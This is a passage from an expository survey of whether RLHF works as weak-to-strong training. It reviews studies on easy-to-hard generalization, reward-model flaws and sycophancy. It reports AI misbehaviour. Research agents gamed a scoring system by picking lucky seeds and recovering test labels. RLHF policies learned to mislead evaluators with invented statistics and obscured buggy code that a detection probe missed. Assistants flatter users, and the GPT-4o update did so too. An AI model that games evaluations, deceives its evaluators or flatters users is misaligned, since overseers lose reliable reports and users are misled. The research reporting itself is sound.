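If raters' mistakes had been severely limiting the assistant, replacing their labels should have helped a good deal, so the average result suggests that Anthropic's raters were accurate enough. The weaker scores in math and coding suggest that human labels on technical prompts, where one might expect raters to be weakest, still contained information that ICM failed to extract. On chat and safety, the model could supply its own labels. If an assistant surpasses its raters in those areas, the ability may come from pretraining, and the raters' labels may only elicit it.

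The scoring limits these conclusions. If the Opus reward model was trained on human preferences, as production reward models usually are, it would tend to share its raters' errors. An assistant that avoided a mistake most raters make might then score no higher, or even lower. The comparison shows that the assistant could do without these human labels by production standards, but it does not show which assistant was more often right on answers that raters misjudge.

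### The 2026 search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also describes the AI agents that Wen and colleagues used to search for better training methods. The supervisor in these experiments had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preference data. Their best PGR was 0.23, so preferences remained a hard case with different models and public data. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

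One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence of varying quality. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of examples and combines this with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the odds for A become

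$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 2.7$$

so A still has a 73% chance of being better. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 31% and the label wins. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and its new opinions then feed into another round.

The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the methods would work elsewhere. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or to work out the correct labels of individual test examples. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding data the agents had not used in the search. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's untrained judgments were weaker.

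They also tried the Bayesian method at production scale, on helpfulness preferences with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences between responses were too faint to correct the labels. In the formula above, a model that gives A and B equal probability contributes odds of 1, so the result is the supervisor's opinion unchanged.

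This test directly addresses whether production models are under-elicited, and its result, taken at face value, suggests there was little to gain. Wen and colleagues think they may have asked the model in the wrong way. They had it choose A or B with a single word and did not try letting it reason first. ICM's success with the same generation of Claude supports this explanation, because the pretrained model supplied usable preferences when ICM considered many comparisons together. Repeating the production test with those preferences would show whether there was much to gain from correcting the raters' labels.

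## Training on easy prompts and performing on hard ones

A developer can try to avoid collecting raters' mistakes instead of correcting them. OpenAI did some of this for InstructGPT by generally telling raters to skip evaluations that required expertise they did not have, according to a footnote in Ouyang et al. Users still send the finished model the kinds of prompts raters skipped, so its performance on those prompts depends on easy-to-hard generalization.

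This weakens the second premise of the argument that RLHF is already weak-to-strong training, because developers who let raters skip hard prompts are not training the model on bad judgments of those prompts. The model may still have to generalize from easy prompts to much harder ones, but few of its training labels are wrong.

Hard prompts can also return during reinforcement learning, when the reward model scores responses in place of the raters. If InstructGPT was trained at that stage on some prompts that raters would have skipped, the policy learned from scores that the reward model extrapolated from easier comparisons.

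### Question answering

Hase and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization on four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college exams in science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and grade-school word problems. They used seven measures of hardness. Six estimated how hard a question is for people, for example from its school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was based on how well other language models learned to predict the answer. Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, but models did worse on the harder questions by every measure.

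The main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, prompted with eight or ten solved examples. On hard test questions, easy examples produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples did, by all six human measures of difficulty. On the science and exam questions, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Results were similar for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and mostly similar when the researchers fine-tuned on 160 examples instead of putting examples in the prompt. The main exception was the word problems, where fine-tuning on short solutions seemed to prepare a model less well for long ones.

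Easy labels can even be the better choice. In experiments that assumed a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Another test gave hard labels twice the error rate of easy ones. Easy labels were better once 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A company might therefore let raters skip hard prompts just to save money or avoid labeling errors.

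Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Even 57% is high, because third-grade science contains almost none of the knowledge that a college physics question requires. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicit knowledge the model already has. To test whether the examples only showed the model what format to use, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy still varied with how hard the examples were, so format was not the whole explanation.

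The researchers could not check whether the models had read the test questions during pretraining, and a model that remembers the answer to a hard question will appear to have generalized to it. People could also establish the answers to all the hard questions, so the results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably.

### Reward models trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the closest match to a reward model scoring prompts that no rater could judge. They used competition problems from the MATH dataset, which have five difficulty levels, and the open Llemma models, which specialize in mathematics. For levels 1 to 3, training included solutions and judgments of whether each step was right, but for levels 4 and 5 the models had only the questions.

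Sun and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems were better at evaluating solutions to hard problems than at producing them. They expected this partly because evaluation is often easier than generation, and partly because a model can check a long solution one step at a time. A hard problem may require an unusual idea, but much of its solution is algebra that also appears in easy problems. A reward model that has learned to spot a bad step can therefore reject many wrong solutions to problems it could not solve.

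They used the reward model in two ways. The first was a weighted vote, in which the policy writes many solutions and each one counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test. Unweighted votes among 256 solutions from models trained on easy problems reached 43% to 46%. Weighting helped more on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

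The second was reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scored attempts at problems of all levels. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 34.0% of problems correctly, slightly more than the 33.0% of the best earlier model, which was trained with supervision at every level. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
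|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions of all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

About 260 of the 500 test problems were at levels 4 and 5. Reinforcement learning therefore added 26 right answers, only three of them on hard problems. With a different set of training solutions, it added 48, seven of them on hard problems. So the 34.0% is weak evidence of transfer to hard problems, although fine-tuning on solutions of all levels did no better on those problems. The weighted vote is stronger evidence. It can use a right answer that appears only occasionally in 1,024 attempts, while the trained policy answered each problem once.

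The reward model also helped with programming. After training only on introductory exercises, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of job-interview-level problems in a single attempt. When a reward model trained on the same exercises picked the best of 16 attempts, the share solved rose to 10.7%.

RLHF raters usually compare whole responses instead of marking steps, so a production reward model may not transfer as well as one trained to check steps. The programming result is encouraging, though, because that reward model was trained only on whether whole programs were right.

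### Where transfer gives out

A chess puzzle test in OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments shows how an average can hide a failure on the hardest cases. Each puzzle had a difficulty rating based on people's attempts to solve it. The researchers trained models of various sizes on correct answers to puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The trained models beat untrained ones on average over the full range of test puzzles, and they often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as untrained models or slightly worse.

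The models had learned from games between players rated 1800 or higher during pretraining, so they had seen a lot of strong play before training on any puzzles. Training on easy puzzles evidently did not bring out more of that ability on the hardest positions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found limited transfer on a wider range of tasks. They defined difficulty by how language models perform, using published results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They fitted a formula from educational testing to these results:

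$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A question is hard if even capable models tend to miss it. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with ability minus difficulty in place of the difference between two rewards.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the others. Models improved most on bins close to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, training on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but performance fell quickly on the harder half of the bins. When the training and test bins were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes dropped below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.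 The pattern also held from hard to easy. Models trained on the hardest reasoning puzzles in one dataset got worse at the easy ones.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work, including that of Hase and colleagues, may have overestimated transfer. But the two studies used different baselines and could both be right about the same model. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions without training, and 61% after training on either easy or hard data. SGR is then 100%, because easy data raised the score as much as hard data did. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of one point and conclude that there was little generalization. On school science questions, they found almost no gain whichever difficulty bin they trained on, while Hase and colleagues found that easy and hard examples worked equally well. Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, so earlier training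 had probably elicited much of what the models knew.

The measure of hardness matters too. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. A training set that is easy by school grade can therefore include many questions that are hard for models, which makes the jump to the test questions smaller than it looks. The OpenAI researchers saw very good transfer from easy to hard questions when GPT-4 rated the difficulty, but they also cautioned that noise in the ratings could be partly responsible. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also got good transfer with their model-based measure. However, they divided the questions more coarsely, into the easiest 30% and the hardest 30%, and ten bins allow much larger gaps.

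In RLHF, raters skip prompts that are hard for people, but how far the training has to generalize depends partly on which prompts are hard for the model. If these two kinds of difficulty are nearly unrelated, raters can judge many of the prompts that are hard for the model, and many of the prompts they skip are easy for it. For example, a generalist may be unable to judge an answer about organic chemistry that the model would have got right anyway. A production model may then have to generalize less far than its raters' limits suggest. This is less likely for work that is hard for both people and models, such as finding a subtle flaw in a long program.

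### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Studies of reinforcement learning often find that models learn little from easy problems, but this is partly a result of the training method. Many of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts a problem several times and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. A simple form of GRPO reinforces each attempt according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

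A model therefore stops learning from problems it always solves. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) measured how often a model solved each training problem, then trained it on either the easiest or the hardest 10%. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, on grade-school word problems of all difficulties. The last column divides the gain from easy problems by the gain from hard ones. This ratio resembles SGR, except that SGR uses only hard test problems.

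| Model | Easiest 10% | Hardest 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 34.2 | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 39.4 | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 40.3 | 91% |

The ratio varies from 10% to 91% with the same data and method. Llama started with much lower scores, so it had a mixture of right and wrong attempts even on its easiest problems. Its attempts at those problems differed in 21% of training steps, compared with 4% for Qwen3-4B.

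Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest problems improved results on a much harder mathematics competition, but that test had 15 questions, and the model solved six instead of five. People can easily label all of the grade-school problems, so the study shows which labels help a model most. It has little bearing on what happens when raters can't label the hard cases.

Problems can also be too hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the best results from problems of medium difficulty, which a model solves some of the time. Training only on hard problems lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points, depending on the model. The hardest grade-school problems worked well for Pikus and colleagues, probably because the models could still solve some of them.

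Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested whether practice on easier problems helps a model start solving hard ones. They used 256 hard mathematics problems that a small Qwen model almost never solved and 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model eventually solved fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. The result was even worse when the added problems were ones it already solved 60% of the time. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving performance where the model already earns reward while hindering progress on everything else.

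One method puts the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt, so that the model sometimes reaches the right answer and has something to learn from. After training, the model does better on the same problems without the hint. The method still needs expert supervision, because someone has to solve the hard problems first.

Other experiments found more transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 easier instances improved on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, and GRPO did best. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and use unfamiliar arrangements of operations, though some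 arrangements remained difficult.

Practice at combining steps during training seems to matter a good deal. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems, where the second requires the answer to the first, also improved performance on chains of three. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five problems only if the model had earlier seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could solve each part. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single operations did not reliably improve performance on tasks that combine them, while training on the combined tasks helped with both. However, *Select and Improve* cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did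 teach models to combine skills they already had.

If RLHF works the same way, raters who can judge a single function but not a whole program would train a model to write good functions without teaching it to fit them together. Vanishing rewards are less likely to be a problem in RLHF, because a reward model gives graded scores. Two acceptable answers to an easy prompt usually still differ in reward, so the policy can keep learning from them.

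### Prompts of an unfamiliar kind

A prompt can be outside the raters' range because it differs in kind from the ones they judged. InstructGPT is the best-known example of transfer to such prompts. A language classifier classified about 96% of its data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues estimate the true share was at least 99%. Code was also rare, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. The researchers describe this as a sign that the model had learned to follow instructions in general.

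The evidence is informal because Ouyang and colleagues did not measure these abilities and chose the published prompts to illustrate them. When asked in another language, InstructGPT often answered in English. In the published coding example, its explanation of a short program was clear but not quite correct. GPT-3 could already do both kinds of task with more careful prompting, and it answered that coding question correctly about half the time. RLHF therefore seems to have elicited abilities that GPT-3 already had.

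InstructGPT also failed on a kind of prompt that requires no expertise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and described several. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because few training prompts contained false premises and the model did not generalize well to those that did. A rater who saw this answer could easily have marked it down, so a model can fail to learn how to handle a kind of prompt even when its answers are easy to judge.

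Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for such failures systematically in reward models. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they trained a model to recognize which of two responses better follows one kind of instruction, then tested it on another kind. The models often did well when the two datasets simply differed a lot. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Python problems was right on 84% of comparisons about US history, where guessing would give 50%. Transfer from easy to hard versions of the same task was also fairly good.

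In other pairs, the researchers designed the test to reveal what the reward model had learned. One type of test offered the responder a reward, such as $100, for disobeying the instruction. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often scored the disobedient response higher. They also gave higher scores to responses that repeated common misconceptions, and to correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones.

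Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a rule that always picks the response that is more predictable according to the pretrained model. The LLaMA reward model made the same choice as this rule on 70% of test comparisons, but it picked the response that better followed instructions on only 66%. The researchers did not find clear evidence that it used predictability itself as a cue. They suggest that it may have learned to recognize traits common in internet text, such as sounding helpful or agreeable.

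The training labels in these experiments were mostly accurate, so raters' mistakes did not cause the failures. Correct labels on ordinary cases fit more than one rule, as they do for the engineer who labels code in the proof by Friedl and colleagues. "Follow the instruction" and "sound like a helpful person" lead to the same response to most requests, and the labels do not favor the first. Larger models transferred better to very different subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to separate such rules.

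Better training methods helped only partly. On the 15 hardest pairs, Clymer and colleagues estimated how much a reward model could improve on the predictability rule. The best of seven methods achieved about a quarter of that improvement, and ordinary fine-tuning about a twelfth. Even the best method was close to chance or worse on six of the 15. These were 2023 models, and the tests were built to make them fail. Developers can add examples of a failure to the training data, but only if they have thought of it and someone can label the examples correctly.

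### Easy labels in a production model

A production model could have high SGR even if its raters' labels were unimportant, because the ability was already there and almost any sensible training would have brought it out. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives some evidence of this for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with an automatic check. Raters' preferences about ordinary conversation could therefore raise a model's mathematics score even if no rater had judged a proof.

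Transfer in the opposite direction was poor. Improving responses to open-ended prompts required a reward model, and gains from automatic checks leveled off regardless of which prompts the researchers used. High accuracy on problems with known answers, which supply most of the evidence for easy-to-hard generalization, therefore does not guarantee good judgment in open-ended work.

Multiple-choice tests also leave out most of what raters judge in a long response, such as whether the model mentions a drug interaction without being offered it as an option and makes clear how certain the evidence is. On easy medical questions, raters can see that a confident answer is right and reward it. A model could learn from this to be confident only when the evidence is strong, or to be confident on every question. Both rules fit the easy labels, and a multiple-choice test on hard questions would not distinguish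 them because it records only which option the model picked.

A developer could measure how much a production model depends on this kind of transfer by training two reward models, one only on prompts that ordinary raters can judge and the other also on specialist prompts labeled by experts. The developer would use each to train a policy, then have other experts compare both policies' answers to new specialist prompts with those of the model before RLHF. If both policies did equally well and much better than the starting model, labels on easy prompts would have been enough. If neither did better than the starting model, raters' labels would have contributed little on those prompts. If the policy trained with expert labels did clearly better than the other, the gap would show how much is lost when raters skip prompts they cannot judge.

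## When training on human approval rewards persuasive mistakes

In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, the student had no influence on the examples its supervisor labeled. But an RLHF policy generates the responses that people judge, so training can raise its approval either by improving its answers or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

### Confident answers look more accurate

A response's tone alone can change how many errors raters see in it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously, as if they hardly knew the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it very well. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked the errors in each response, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

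The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. They also misjudged cautious responses, reporting more factual errors in them than in ordinary responses. The researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

A separate group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed, though this may be because good answers tend to sound assertive. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such scores would reward a policy for sounding confident, which is much easier than getting more facts right.

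Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B. At the same quality score, the Llama model was more assertive. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. The two models differ in size, data and much else, so RLHF may not be the reason.

### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy learns to exploit weaknesses like these. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could measure both how often a model was right and how often people thought it was right.

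The first task used questions from the QuALITY reading dataset, each reduced to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage of about 5,000 tokens. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had passed a trial that removed people who just agreed with the model.

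In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a set of algorithmic coding challenges. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests for its problem, an average of 34.

The researchers trained the models using substitutes for these evaluators' verdicts. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on earlier human verdicts about similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward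 predicted the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as one evaluator predicted another's.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter models against these rewards and compared them with the same models before RLHF. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose. The table gives approval in percentage points and the other measures as percentages before and after RLHF. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

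| Setup | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Evaluators were not much better than chance on the reading questions even before RLHF, and in one of the setups they became worse than chance afterwards. Wen and colleagues calculated the rise in false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain it. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

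The evaluators' comments and the responses themselves show what RLHF changed. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes defended one option and ended up arguing for the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented evidence that people believed, including statistics. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was organized clearly enough for an evaluator to find the bug.

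Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe on the model's internal features. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, although the same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What the reward model could not see

In December 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique based on the experiment's code. They found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. A reward model with only a question, two options and an argument can judge whether the argument sounds good but cannot check whether the answer is right.

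The policy received the passage, but the code cut it to under 500 tokens. The critics had GPT-4o check the remaining text, and it rated the text insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. When the critics reran the training, the policy learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time. It could rarely find the right answer and was not rewarded for doing so, so persuasion was the main way left to raise its score.

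The critics then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model, which was trained on human preferences.

The original team answered that it had limited the reward models deliberately, because real judges with limited time cannot check a long text either. It added that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the paper did not explain the choice. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so readers could not have learned much from the list.

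The critique attributes the original result entirely to the missing information, but when the critics cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered as well. The critics also reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so a policy that is right 72% of the time could still defend its remaining wrong answers more persuasively than before.

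These objections apply less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense programs, but most descriptions were complete and the evaluators could run the programs. However, the result is weaker evidence about human feedback because the reward was an automatic check designed to resemble human judgment.

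The reading experiment is best understood as a test of a judge who cannot check the answer at all. Its reward model lacked the text it needed, which developers of production systems would normally provide. But a generalist who compares two answers about tax law without time to look anything up has little more to go on than that reward model did.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to win approval by agreeing with users or flattering them when it shouldn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

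To see whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two responses. GPT-4 described how each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used those differences to predict the crowdworker's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though its effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

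Sharma and colleagues also took 266 common misconceptions and paired a correction of each with a persuasive response that agreed with the user. When the correction gave no explanation, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

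The hardest misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. The reward model may therefore have learned those mistakes in pretraining rather than from raters.

Using this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, though it showed some sycophancy before this training began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often.

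Later research suggests that preference data plays a smaller role. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. For three datasets of human preferences, they had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers who imagined they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

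The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | 12.5 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| High stakes | 2.9 | 16.3 | 1.8 |

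Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate, and there is hardly any in Community Alignment. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users strongly favored agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Their preference for agreement also grew as the stakes rose, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' preference shrank. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

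Even a weak preference can have a large effect after reinforcement learning. Leaving out ties, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time. If a reward model learned this and two responses were otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry formula would put their rewards about 0.355 apart. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by

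$$e^{0.355/0.1} \approx 35$$

Responses are rarely equal in other ways, and the crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness, which may be why Claude 2's training had no uniform effect.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values they expected to favor agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had AI judges score a small model's responses by them. After training, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model whose judges played down those values. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points without further training.

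### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favor agreeable responses.

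The company did not publish the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank response 1 point higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If user feedback has 10% of the weight, the frank response leads by $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$. If it has 30%, the flattering response leads by 0.2, so the policy learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

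Checks before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but their trial was hardly an independent check because it measured the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

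OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later post, OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before release, let behavioral problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

The episode is often cited as a failure of RLHF, but it involved ratings by users, which differ from labels by paid raters. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is judging an answer to their own question without guidelines, and the answer may flatter them. A paid rater usually judges someone else's conversation according to written instructions. OpenAI did not say what its primary signal consisted of. If it came partly from paid raters, their labels helped prevent sycophancy until users' ratings outweighed them.

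Users' approval is a weak signal in much the same way as a hurried rater's. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, and others in which they trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

### A programmer's explanation for bad coding habits

Raters can also teach habits that only an expert would object to. Ryan Lopopolo, a software engineer, makes this argument about code in *Aligned to whom?* (2026). For example, models often add an unnecessary `isRecord`, a helper function that checks whether a value is an object with named fields. Another example is overly defensive exception handling, which can hide failures a programmer would want to know about. He says every instance of such code exists "because a non-expert rewarded the model for these behaviors during training",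 and that automatic raters, rubrics and evaluations spread bad habits in the same way.

The essay offers no data for this. Lopopolo relies on expertise in software and experience inside AI companies. That background makes the complaint about the code credible but does not establish what caused the problems. Models could also have picked up these habits from code in their pretraining data, or from automatic tests that penalize a crash more than a hidden failure.

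The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives the idea some indirect support. Their evaluators often looked first for lines that might crash on unusual inputs, and the model wrote fewer such lines after RLHF. A hurried reviewer could reward defensive code without noticing that it is bad. But the reward in that experiment came from two simple tests, so a model can learn to write more defensively without any non-expert rewarding it.

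A developer could test the claim by counting how often these habits appear before and after each stage of training. It could also show experts and ordinary raters pairs of programs that differ only in whether they include the unnecessary checks. If ordinary raters preferred the defensive versions, experts did not, and the habit became more common during RLHF, that would be good evidence for Lopopolo's explanation.

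### Whether the models knew better

These cases count as weak-to-strong training only if the models could have done better than the judgments they learned from. On some tasks they clearly could. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could match to the right poet. When a user credited a poem to someone else, the assistants often discussed it as that person's work without naming the real poet.

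Claude 2's reward model could also identify truthful responses better than its normal scores showed. When the researchers added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, the reward model selected more truthful responses without further training. The low PGR for reward modeling in the 2023 experiments left open whether production reward models are under-elicited. This result suggests that Claude 2's was, at least on questions where the truth was unwelcome.

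For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for being correct, which serves as a strong ceiling. Correctness rose on both tasks, and training with rewards modeled on human judgment had recovered almost none of that improvement. With the correctness reward, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than they did after training on modeled human judgment. On the reading questions, the model's explanations became unconvincing because nothing rewarded it for explaining well.

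The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored already gave more balanced answers, so the update had made the model worse at something it could do. Training on approval had made it more agreeable because users tend to favor agreement. This change did not depend on information that users lacked.

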